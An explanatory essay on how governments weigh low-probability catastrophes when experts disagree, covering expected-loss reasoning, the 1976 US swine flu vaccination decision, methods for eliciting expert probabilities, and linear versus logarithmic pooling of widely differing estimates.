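# How governments decide about low-probability catastrophes when experts disagree

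## What makes a contested catastrophe hard to decide about

Some dangers are unlikely in any given year but would do enormous harm, such as a pandemic deadlier than Covid-19 or a large asteroid impact. Governments can spend money to make these events rarer or less harmful, and they usually ask experts how likely the events are before deciding how much to spend. The experts disagree widely about several of them. Some think the chance is high enough to justify a large expense now, while others with similar qualifications and access to the same published evidence think it is negligible. The government has to decide despite this disagreement, since carrying on as before is also a choice.

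Governments have faced this problem mainly in four fields. In pandemic preparedness, health ministries buy vaccines, masks and drugs for outbreaks whose date and severity they cannot predict. In asteroid defence, space agencies look for objects that could strike the Earth, and someone has to decide how probable an impact must be before anyone acts. Gain-of-function research gives organisms new or enhanced properties. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, and they might help to stop a pandemic or might start one. Climate tipping points are thresholds beyond which a change in a system sustains itself and is hard to reverse. One example of such a change is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the ocean currents that carry heat towards northern Europe. Catastrophe from artificial intelligence is a more recent concern, and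 expert estimates of its probability range from a fraction of one percent to about 50 percent.

### Terms and a worked example

A credence is the probability a person assigns to something. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is reporting a credence, and so is an epidemiologist who gives a 2% chance of a pandemic next year, though the forecaster can draw on thousands of similar days and the epidemiologist on only a handful of pandemics. A tail risk is an outcome with a low probability and very large harm. It becomes a contested tail risk when qualified experts assign it probabilities so different that they support different decisions. If one expert says 5% and another says 8%, but both figures justify the same measure, the government can decide without resolving the disagreement.

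Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million. Measured this way, the benefit of a precaution is how much it lowers the expected loss.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's annual economic output. One group of experts gives it a 5% chance of happening within five years, and the other gives it 0.01%. A measure costing $10 billion would halve the chance, whatever it is.

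| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe within five years | 5% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss without the measure | $500 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected benefit of halving the chance | $250 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $25 | 5 cents |

By the first group's figure the measure is a bargain, and by the second group's it wastes nineteen dollars in every twenty. Better accounting will not rescue the government here. The measure could cost twice as much or half as much, or the catastrophe could cost $20 trillion, and neither group would change its advice. The two credences differ by a factor of 500, and that difference decides the matter. (Real cases are messier, because experts also quarrel about how well the measure works.)

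### What the experts disagree about

Experts sometimes disagree because they lack evidence. Two astronomers may give different odds that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth, mostly because they have too few observations of its orbit, and more observations will bring their estimates closer. This is the easiest kind of disagreement for a government to deal with, because it can pay for more evidence.

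Disagreement about the model is harder. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives an example from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a 90% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between two and five degrees, which leaves about 5% for more than five. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that nobody knows how that last 5% is spread. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, nearly all of it sits just above five degrees, and warming beyond about six is very unlikely. If they follow a fat-tailed curve, in which extremes are much more common, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. Both curves fit the same published range. Fat tails also occur in real data. The largest monthly rise in US share prices between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, whereas a bell curve with the same average and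 spread would predict a record of about 16%. The observations that would best distinguish the two curves are the extremes, which are rare and, in the climate case, harmful.

Experts can also agree on the probability but disagree about values, meaning how bad the outcome would be and how much weight to give it. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who gave $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction. Other estimates are far higher. If the catastrophe in the example were extinction, valued at Posner's minimum, the measure would be worth $30 billion even at the second group's probability of 0.01%, and both groups would recommend it. An official who hears two experts give opposite advice therefore needs to find out whether they disagree about the chance or the loss, because more research on the chance won't settle a dispute about the loss.

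Deep uncertainty exists when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, widens the term to cover disagreement about values as well. Phillips-Robins thinks the concept is incoherent for practical policymaking. The argument, which goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, is that people act as if they had probabilities because they have no alternative. A pedestrian at a crossing must either walk or wait, and her choice roughly reveals what she thinks the odds are. Likewise, a government that weighs expected losses and turns down the $10 billion measure is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.2%, the level at which the measure's benefit equals its cost, even if its ministers insist that the chance is unknowable.

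That seems right, but it establishes only that a decision fits some range of probabilities, and leaves open whether anyone has good grounds for a figure inside the range. Phillips-Robins quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who says one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks who would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that the cure for bad estimates is better ones, but that works only if someone can tell which estimates are better.

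### Why track records do not settle it

Decades without a catastrophe may do little to settle which of two forecasts is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.01%, and fifty years pass without one. The chance of that happening was about 61% if the first forecaster is right and 99.5% if the second is. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should now lean towards the second, but only by about 62 to 38.

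Medical statisticians have a rule of thumb for how long the wait has to be. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3 divided by *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed the rule to surgeons who boasted of operations without a single death. After 31 such operations, the death rate could still be nearly 10%. If each year counts as a trial, it takes about 300 years without a catastrophe to exclude a chance of 1% a year, which is roughly equivalent to the first group's 5% in five years. The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same, and for a new technology there may be no relevant past at all.

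A government might instead ask who forecasts well in general. Forecasting researchers score people's forecasts on many questions once the answers are known. The best performers, called superforecasters, are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the term, does not offer that record as a guide to tail risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that the research programme aimed to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolve quickly.

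Forecasters' scores are also a poor guide to how well they judge small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every risk smaller than that, some of them enormously. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score, they would need to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, report a more general result about forecasts of quantities such as rainfall. They find that no proper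 scoring rule, meaning one that rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe, can distinguish the true distribution from one whose tails are wrong. They offer other diagnostic tools and test them on European rainfall, for which there are plenty of past forecasts and outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor go a little too far in concluding that a habit of overestimating tail risks is undetectable in practice. Their huge numbers come from mixing a few remote events into a great many ordinary ones. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, when the true chance of each was one in ten thousand, would expect about three to happen and would probably see none. But those events would have to be something other than the catastrophe at issue, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over to it. None of this favours the low estimates either. A forecaster who gives zero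 to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, but for an unprecedented catastrophe that penalty comes too late to help.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts for predictions about nuclear, biological, climate and AI risks, some for the next few years and some for 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found correlations close to zero between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about the long-run risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Thirty-eight questions over three years is limited evidence, but these results would not have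 helped a government use past accuracy to decide which group to trust about the long-run risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that asteroids are the exception. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur, because they understand the physical relation between size and frequency well enough.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government can act on a danger that was not there (a false positive) or fail to act on one that was (a false negative). With the same information, reducing one kind of error means making more of the other. Researchers disagree about how to strike the balance. Tetlock and colleagues say their programme seeks many hits with few false alarms, while the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors put warning of systemic danger first, even if that brings many false alarms.

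*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, found few confirmed cases of governments regulating imaginary dangers, which critics of precaution often say happens all the time. Of 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, Hansen and Tickner judged four to be genuine false alarms: the American swine flu programme of 1976, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The count is low partly because the definition was strict. A case qualified only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. This excludes costly measures against dangers that science never resolves, so the number of unnecessary measures may well be higher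 than four.

Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether a government did too much or too little about a tail risk. If the first group in the example is right, there is still a 95% chance that the catastrophe won't happen within five years without the measure. A minister will therefore most likely see no catastrophe whether or not they spend the $10 billion, but will have to justify the expense if they do.

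As French health minister in 2009, Roselyne Bachelot stepped up mask production and ordered enough vaccine for 42 million people against the H1N1 influenza virus. Fewer than six million agreed to have it, the virus faded, and critics accused her of squandering €1 billion, according to *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic* in The Irish Times. France had about a billion surgical masks in 2010 but only 117 million when Covid-19 arrived. In July 2020 a parliamentary inquiry was questioning former health ministers, including Bachelot, about the decline, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. It is hard to show that the criticism of 2009 caused the stock to run down. But Bachelot alone was quickly blamed for overspending, whereas the charge of being unprepared came a decade later, after several ministers had held the post.

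Elections may push the same way. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election returns. They found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before one, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 of later damage. Later work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised by the 2035 Initiative in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, suggests that the public values preparedness more than legislators typically think. If so, politicians' beliefs about voters are a bigger obstacle than the voters themselves, though the effect on budgets could be much the same. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 officials and other policy specialists. A senior epidemiologist told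 them that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding from year to year. Another interviewee described asking a treasury for preparedness money and having no standard definition of preparedness to offer when the treasury asked about the return.

### The steps of a decision

A government still has to decide despite these difficulties, and it can at least do so in steps that others can follow and criticise. First, it asks the experts for their probabilities and reasons. It then combines the probabilities into one figure by some formula, or keeps the range. Next, it chooses a rule for getting from those figures to a decision, which may be to minimise expected loss or something more cautious. It then acts, for example by building a stockpile, issuing a permit, imposing a ban, or agreeing to act once a particular warning sign appears. Finally, it reviews the decision as evidence comes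 in, preferably on a date fixed at the start.

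## Asking experts for probabilities, and the swine flu decision of 1976

In March 1976 the United States government decided to vaccinate its whole population against a strain of influenza that had killed one man. Its scientific advisers had rough probabilities of a pandemic in mind but kept them to themselves, and when a cabinet secretary asked for a figure, an official told him the probability was unknown. Joseph Califano, who took over the Department of Health, Education and Welfare in 1977, wanted to learn from the decision, so he commissioned a study from Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. Their study, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reconstructs events from official files and interviews with as many participants as they could reach.

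### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey, began to fall ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February Walter Dowdle, the laboratory chief at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), reported that four recruits, including the dead man, had swine flu. Blood tests later indicated that the virus had passed from person to person among more than 200 recruits.

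Influenza specialists had reason to worry because they believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have any protection against it. Many also believed that pandemics occurred about every eleven years, which made the next one due by 1979. That theory rested on very few cases. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, Dowdle (2006) later counted gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years between recognised pandemics since 1890, and concluded that they followed no predictable pattern. There were also grounds for doubt in 1976, because the usual winter strain had easily outcompeted the new virus at the camp, and by March nobody had found it spreading anywhere else.

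CDC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg report in their chapter *Sencer Decides* that nobody at the meeting thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza virologists, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have had figures between 2% and 20% in mind, but they did not argue them at the meeting. Some gave their figures anonymously to an academic study a few weeks later, and Neustadt and Fineberg heard about the figures in interviews after the programme ended. The committee agreed that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone, and that there should be a plan for administering it.

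The difference between 2% and 20% could have changed the advice. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion, and that buying and administering the vaccine would cost about $1 a person, or $213 million for the whole population. If vaccination prevented half the loss, then on economic grounds alone, vaccinating everybody would have been worthwhile at any chance of an epidemic above about 7%. So a member who privately thought the chance was 2% and one who thought it was 20% had reason to disagree about vaccinating everybody, but they left the meeting without learning that their figures differed.

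Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, came closest to raising the question. A reporter who was there remembered him asking at what point, in the spread of the disease and in the preparations, the government should stop getting ready to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Alexander was a mild man, and nobody answered him. David Sencer, the director of CDC, chaired the meeting and did not encourage him to say more. Sencer's staff had dismissed stockpiling the day before. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, whereas influenza made people ill within days, and the staff feared that air travellers would spread the virus around the country before doctors could use a stockpile.

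Sencer then wrote a nine-page memorandum, meant to reach President Ford. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza, and he presented manufacture, planning and vaccination as a single "go or no go" decision that had to be made within two weeks. Manufacturers did need a decision by then to secure their supply of fertilised eggs, but the deadline didn't apply to vaccination, which could not start for months. Sencer offered four options, but Neustadt and Fineberg think he framed three of them so that they would be rejected.

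On 15 March Sencer met David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. James Dickson, a senior health official at the meeting, recalled that Mathews asked him for the probability and that he replied, "Unknown." According to Neustadt and Fineberg in *Cooper Endorses*, Mathews took this to mean at least that the probability was greater than zero, which he thought was enough reason to act if there was time. He added that a politician could not tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only two or five percent.

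This inference would justify acting against almost any imaginable catastrophe, since the probability is nearly always greater than zero. It also leaves out the chance that the measure itself does harm. Mathews might have reached the same decision by better reasoning, because a 5% chance of a bad enough pandemic does justify a large expense, but he would have had to ask how bad the pandemic was likely to be.

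The advice had blurred the difference between a pandemic of mild influenza and a repeat of 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some committee members may have had the same low figure in mind for spread and, separately, for severity. If both figures were 2%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If a repeat killed 500,000 people, that would still be an expected loss of 200 lives. Yet later that morning, only five days after the committee met, Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

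Ford wanted to hear any disagreement for himself, so on 24 March he met a group of scientists at the White House. They included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines and rarely agreed. According to *Ford Announces*, the President asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and nobody spoke. He then offered to speak privately in the Oval Office with anyone who had doubts, and waited there for a while. Alexander could not take up the offer because he had not been invited. Several of the guests thought the meeting was staged, and Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak. Another later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until they were sure the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon.

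### Forty million vaccinations and no pandemic

Vaccination began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and the manufacturers' demand for protection against lawsuits. By 16 December more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. But Neustadt and Fineberg found almost no swine flu. In *Starting and Stopping* they mention only one case, in Concordia, Missouri, that doctors could not trace directly to pigs.

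In November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found signs of a higher risk among the vaccinated. Officials did not know how large the risk was, so they could not describe it on the consent form. With no sign of a pandemic, they suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

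The study *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* later counted 1,098 cases of the syndrome from October 1976 to January 1977, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. It put the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. A 2003 scientific review reached about the same figure, according to CDC's page *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*. At that rate, vaccinating 40 million people would cause roughly 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death for every two million vaccinations, or about 20 in all.

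These numbers are small compared with those of even a moderate pandemic, but the officials had not allowed for any such harm. Reuel Stallones, who had summed up the consensus on 10 March, described the committee's logic to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table with four cells: a programme or none, a pandemic or none. The public suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. On that view, a programme cannot turn out worse than doing nothing, so the probability of a pandemic does not matter. But if a programme without a pandemic has any downside, such as side effects, expense or lost trust in CDC, the choice does depend on that probability.

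### The criticism and the defence

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg say that manufacture of the vaccine could reasonably begin at the first hint of a killer virus, but that mass injection needed more evidence than anybody had in 1976. They would have made injection wait for a trigger, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts an agreed action. Their example is a second outbreak of a given size. They also think that the vagueness of the advice made the decision hard to revisit. Ford had heard that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. Months later, with no new outbreak, both statements were still true, so he had no grounds for changing his mind.

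Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Nearly thirty years later, Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme at CDC, gave their side in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They point out that the vaccine industry was about to slaughter the roosters it used to fertilise its eggs, and could not then have resumed production for several months. Officials also feared that if they waited for proof of spread, the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. In 1918 widespread outbreaks had come months after the first cases in spring, so the quiet after Fort Dix was little evidence that the virus would not spread. Sencer and Millar also argue that the programme's $137 million was trivial next to the possible cost of a pandemic, and that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

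This is a good defence of manufacturing the vaccine. They concede more about vaccination, saying that the decision to begin it on the strength of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. They also regret Ford's prominent role, partly because a presidential initiative is harder to stop. They say CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918 and that a member of the secretary's staff brought it up. That is difficult to accept, because the list of facts in Sencer's own memorandum linked the virus to the 1918–19 pandemic and gave the American death toll.

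Whether a stockpile would have worked is less clear than Neustadt and Fineberg suggest. In April, experts convened by the World Health Organization listed storing the vaccine in bulk as the first option for countries that made it. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner 2010) argues that this advice owed much to necessity, because hardly any other country could have made enough vaccine for a mass campaign. It also argues that stockpiling would have failed in a real pandemic. Surveillance was patchy and would probably have missed the virus until it was causing epidemics, and in 1957 and 1968 less than six months had passed between the discovery of the virus and the peak of the pandemic.

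Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a second outbreak. That seems optimistic. The programme vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and even at that rate it would have needed 33 weeks to reach everyone. People would presumably have come forward faster with the disease in the next town, but how much faster is hard to say. Neustadt and Fineberg are right that manufacture and vaccination should have been separate decisions. But to judge whether waiting was safe, officials needed an estimate of how quickly the virus might spread, and nobody had asked for one in that form.

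### How to ask

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. The first step is to define the event and the date. "A pandemic is possible" covers everything from a mild wave of illness to another 1918. An appendix to *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) lists questions that would have been more useful. The first questions cover the chances of no outbreak, of only sporadic outbreaks, and of an epidemic, and within what time. Later ones cover how many people would fall ill and how many would die. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of an epidemic by the following spring, and a 5% chance that an epidemic, if it comes, would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Together, these imply a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe. If that looks wrong to her, she can work out which of the two figures she doesn't believe.

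Each expert then privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise people tend to defer to whoever is most eminent or speaks first. President Ford called on Salk first and Sabin second, and both supported vaccination. Anyone who objected after that would have been contradicting the country's two most famous vaccine scientists in front of the President.

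The experts also need to give their probabilities before anyone discusses what the government can afford or carry out. Dowdle, who was at the World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, recommends assessing a risk separately from deciding how to manage it. Dehner thinks the Americans and the experts in Geneva both mixed the two in 1976. The Americans could vaccinate everybody and stressed the danger, while the experts in Geneva mostly came from countries that could not, and they played it down.

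Many surveys, including most of those about AI, stop at the private estimates. In a full elicitation, the experts then discuss why their estimates differ. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that one person may expect a mild pandemic and another may see a remote chance of a severe one, and that both can favour immunisation without discovering the difference. After the discussion, the experts privately revise their estimates. The organiser reports the full spread and the dissenters' reasons along with any combined figure, though choosing a formula for combining the estimates raises its own problems.

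The omitted dissent became public on the evening of Ford's announcement in 1976, when CBS News reported that unnamed doctors and officials considered the programme premature. James Cavanaugh, the White House aide who had helped assemble the experts, was startled, because Sencer had told him the advisory committee was unanimous.

The appendix ends with a more general form of Alexander's question: what new information would change your recommendations, and how? Neustadt and Fineberg would ask this of every group of experts, and they consider it the best substitute for numbers when experts refuse to give them.

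The choice of experts also matters. Kilbourne hoped the programme would show the country the value of preventive medicine, and Stallones saw a chance to raise the standing of epidemiology, which he thought undervalued. Neustadt and Fineberg thought scientists from outside the influenza field should have checked the specialists' logic. A vaccination programme also depends on things outside the expertise of virologists, such as how many people will accept the vaccine. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, had hoped to vaccinate 95% of the population. In August, 53% of respondents told Gallup they intended to have the vaccine, and about a fifth of the population eventually did.

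### Delphi and Cooke's method

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a written questionnaire separately. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts then answer again. There are usually two or more rounds. The experts never have to meet, so it is harder for a famous one to sway the others.

Schoenbaum and colleagues used Delphi on swine flu in April and May 1976, just after Ford's announcement. Their 15 participants included some of the scientists involved in the decision. Dowdle reports that the group put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10%, and thought an epidemic would more likely resemble those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918. Some participants resented having to quantify their judgments, according to *Reflections*, but did so. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that, at 10%,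 offering the vaccine to everyone was not the most economical policy. A programme for adults aged 25 and over made economic sense if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The paper came out on 30 September, the day before vaccination began.

Delphi answers usually converge from round to round. Some people change their answers because they have read a better argument, and others because they don't like being far from the middle. A narrow final spread therefore doesn't show that the answer is accurate, and the organiser should publish the first-round answers as well. Delphi also has no built-in test of whether any of the participants are good at estimating.

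The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed such a test in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Besides the questions of interest, experts answer test questions whose answers they don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low figure that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about two of the answers to 20 test questions should fall outside the low and high figures. If eight do, the expert is probably overconfident.

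Cooke turns this comparison into a calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least that large by chance. An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. Experts who do well on both scores get more weight in the combined answer.

In 1976, test questions would have been easy to find for some of what the government needed to know, such as how much vaccine an egg would yield or how well children would respond to a single dose. They would have been much harder to find for the chance of a pandemic, because influenza specialists had good observations of only three pandemics. A set of twenty questions, like track records generally, is also far too short to test how well an expert judges very small probabilities. Cooke's method is therefore most useful for the measurable factors in a catastrophe.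 To estimate the chance of the catastrophe itself, a government may have to rely on something like Delphi and accept that nobody has tested the experts on that kind of question.

### Words or numbers

Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Many of the doctors and scientists whom Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed felt the same. They thought it unprofessional to give a figure that was a judgment rather than a scientific measurement, and they expected the public to misunderstand it. This objection has some force, because a reader who sees only "10%" can't tell that it rests on just three pandemics.

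Words can hide how much experts disagree about a probability. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

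Some organisations have since tried to standardise what such words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors a scale of likelihood terms in its 2010 guidance on uncertainty, and American intelligence agencies have one in a 2015 directive on analytic standards.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
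| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest phrase on the scale | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("remote") |

Both organisations treat confidence separately from likelihood. The IPCC rates confidence from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. This partly answers the doctors' objection, since an expert can call an event unlikely and add that the evidence for this is thin. The intelligence directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't mistake "high confidence" for "high probability".

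The scales are less useful for tail risks. On the IPCC's scale, two experts would both call a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely" even if one put it at 0.5% and the other at one in a million, a 5,000-fold difference. The American scale has no phrase for anything below 1%.

Readers also tend to ignore the official definitions. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, tested the IPCC's probability phrases on people in 24 countries. People generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, which would lead them to overestimate the chance of a remote danger. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

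Some evidence also suggests that precise probabilities carry more information than broad categories. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts to broad categories like those in official scales. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. The forecasts covered questions settled within months or a few years, so the result may not hold for the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

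An expert who doubts her figure can give a range and say what it is based on. On 15 March 1976 Dickson could have told Mathews that most of the advisers put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, and that one eminent virologist put it much higher. Dickson could also have said that all of them were reasoning from three past pandemics and that few expected this one to be severe.

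## Combining expert probabilities that differ widely

Even after careful questioning, a government's experts may give probabilities that are far apart. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one using a stated formula. In the example at the start, one group put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 5% and the other at 0.01%. The two most common formulas give pooled probabilities for this pair that differ by a factor of eleven.

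### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If the experts give p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

With equal weights, 5% and 0.01% pool to about 2.5%.

The logarithmic pool works on odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the pool as the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds:

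log o = w₁ log o₁ + w₂ log o₂ + …

For two equally weighted experts, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. In the example, the result is odds of about 1 to 436, or a probability of about 0.23%. Both pooled figures are above the 0.2% at which the $10 billion measure would pay for itself, though the second is only slightly higher.

The two pools react very differently when one of the groups changes its mind.

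| First group | Second group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.23% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.33% |
| 5% | 0.001% | 2.5% | 0.07% |
| 5% | 0 | 2.5% | 0 |

When estimates differ widely, the highest one largely determines the linear pool. If nine experts say 0.01% and a tenth says 5%, the linear pool is 0.51%, about fifty times the estimate the nine gave. The logarithmic pool is instead highly sensitive to estimates near zero. If nine experts say 5% and the tenth says one in a billion, the logarithmic pool is 0.9%. If the tenth says zero, the pool is zero regardless of the other estimates.

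*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool for someone who knows nothing about the subject, hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and has no idea which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give 5.5%, whereas the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%. The argument applies well to disagreements about models. If there is an even chance that the first group in the example has the right model, the combined probability can't fall below 2.5%, however low the second group's estimate is.

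The case for the logarithmic pool is stronger when the experts have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes two people looking for a monster under three beds. One looks under the first bed, the other looks under the second, and neither sees anything. Each knows only about their own search, so each gives the third bed a probability of about 50%. Together, their searches point strongly to the third bed. The linear pool still gives it 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it more than 90%.

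It also copes better with new evidence. Suppose both groups learn of a warning sign that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first group's figure rises to 34% and the second's to 0.1%, and the linear pool of the new figures is 17%. If the government had pooled first and then updated its 2.5%, it would have reached 20%. The logarithmic pool comes to 2.2% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and *Combining probability distributions* (2015) lists it among the reasons for the method's popularity. (The linear pool's two answers do agree if the government also shifts some weight to the first group, which had made the sign look more likely.)

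But the logarithmic pool can go badly wrong when someone splits a question into parts. Suppose one expert gives an engineered pandemic a 5% chance and a natural one 0.01%, and another expert gives the reverse. Both put the total chance of a pandemic at about 5%, but pooling the two kinds separately gives 0.23% for each, so the total is less than 0.5%. The linear pool gives a total of about 5% whether the two kinds are pooled separately or together. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) mentions this advantage of the linear pool, but still favors the logarithmic one if the experts' data are certain to be distinct.

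Careless answers also push up the average estimate for a remote catastrophe. An expert who believes the probability is 0.01% might carelessly write 1%, but she can't err downwards by nearly as much, because no probability is below zero. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random errors of this kind push a plain average towards 50%.

A government may as well calculate both pools. If they support the same decision, it doesn't need to choose between them. If they don't, it should find out whether the low estimate rests on evidence that the other group lacks, or whether someone just picked a tiny number to mean that the event won't happen.

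### Weights, shared sources and the choice of experts

The weights largely determine the combined probability, but neither formula specifies them. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) treats a weight as a measure of how much the person combining the forecasts trusts the expert. In the example, if the first group gets a tenth of the weight, the linear pool gives 0.51% and the logarithmic pool gives 0.02%. If it gets nine-tenths, they give 4.5% and 2.7%.

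One remedy is to weight experts by their past accuracy. This works for forecasts of rainfall or sales, where the weights can be updated as frequent results come in. Cooke's method similarly scores experts on test questions. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there are almost no results to score. In the example, five years without a catastrophe should shift the weights only from 50–50 to about 49–51.

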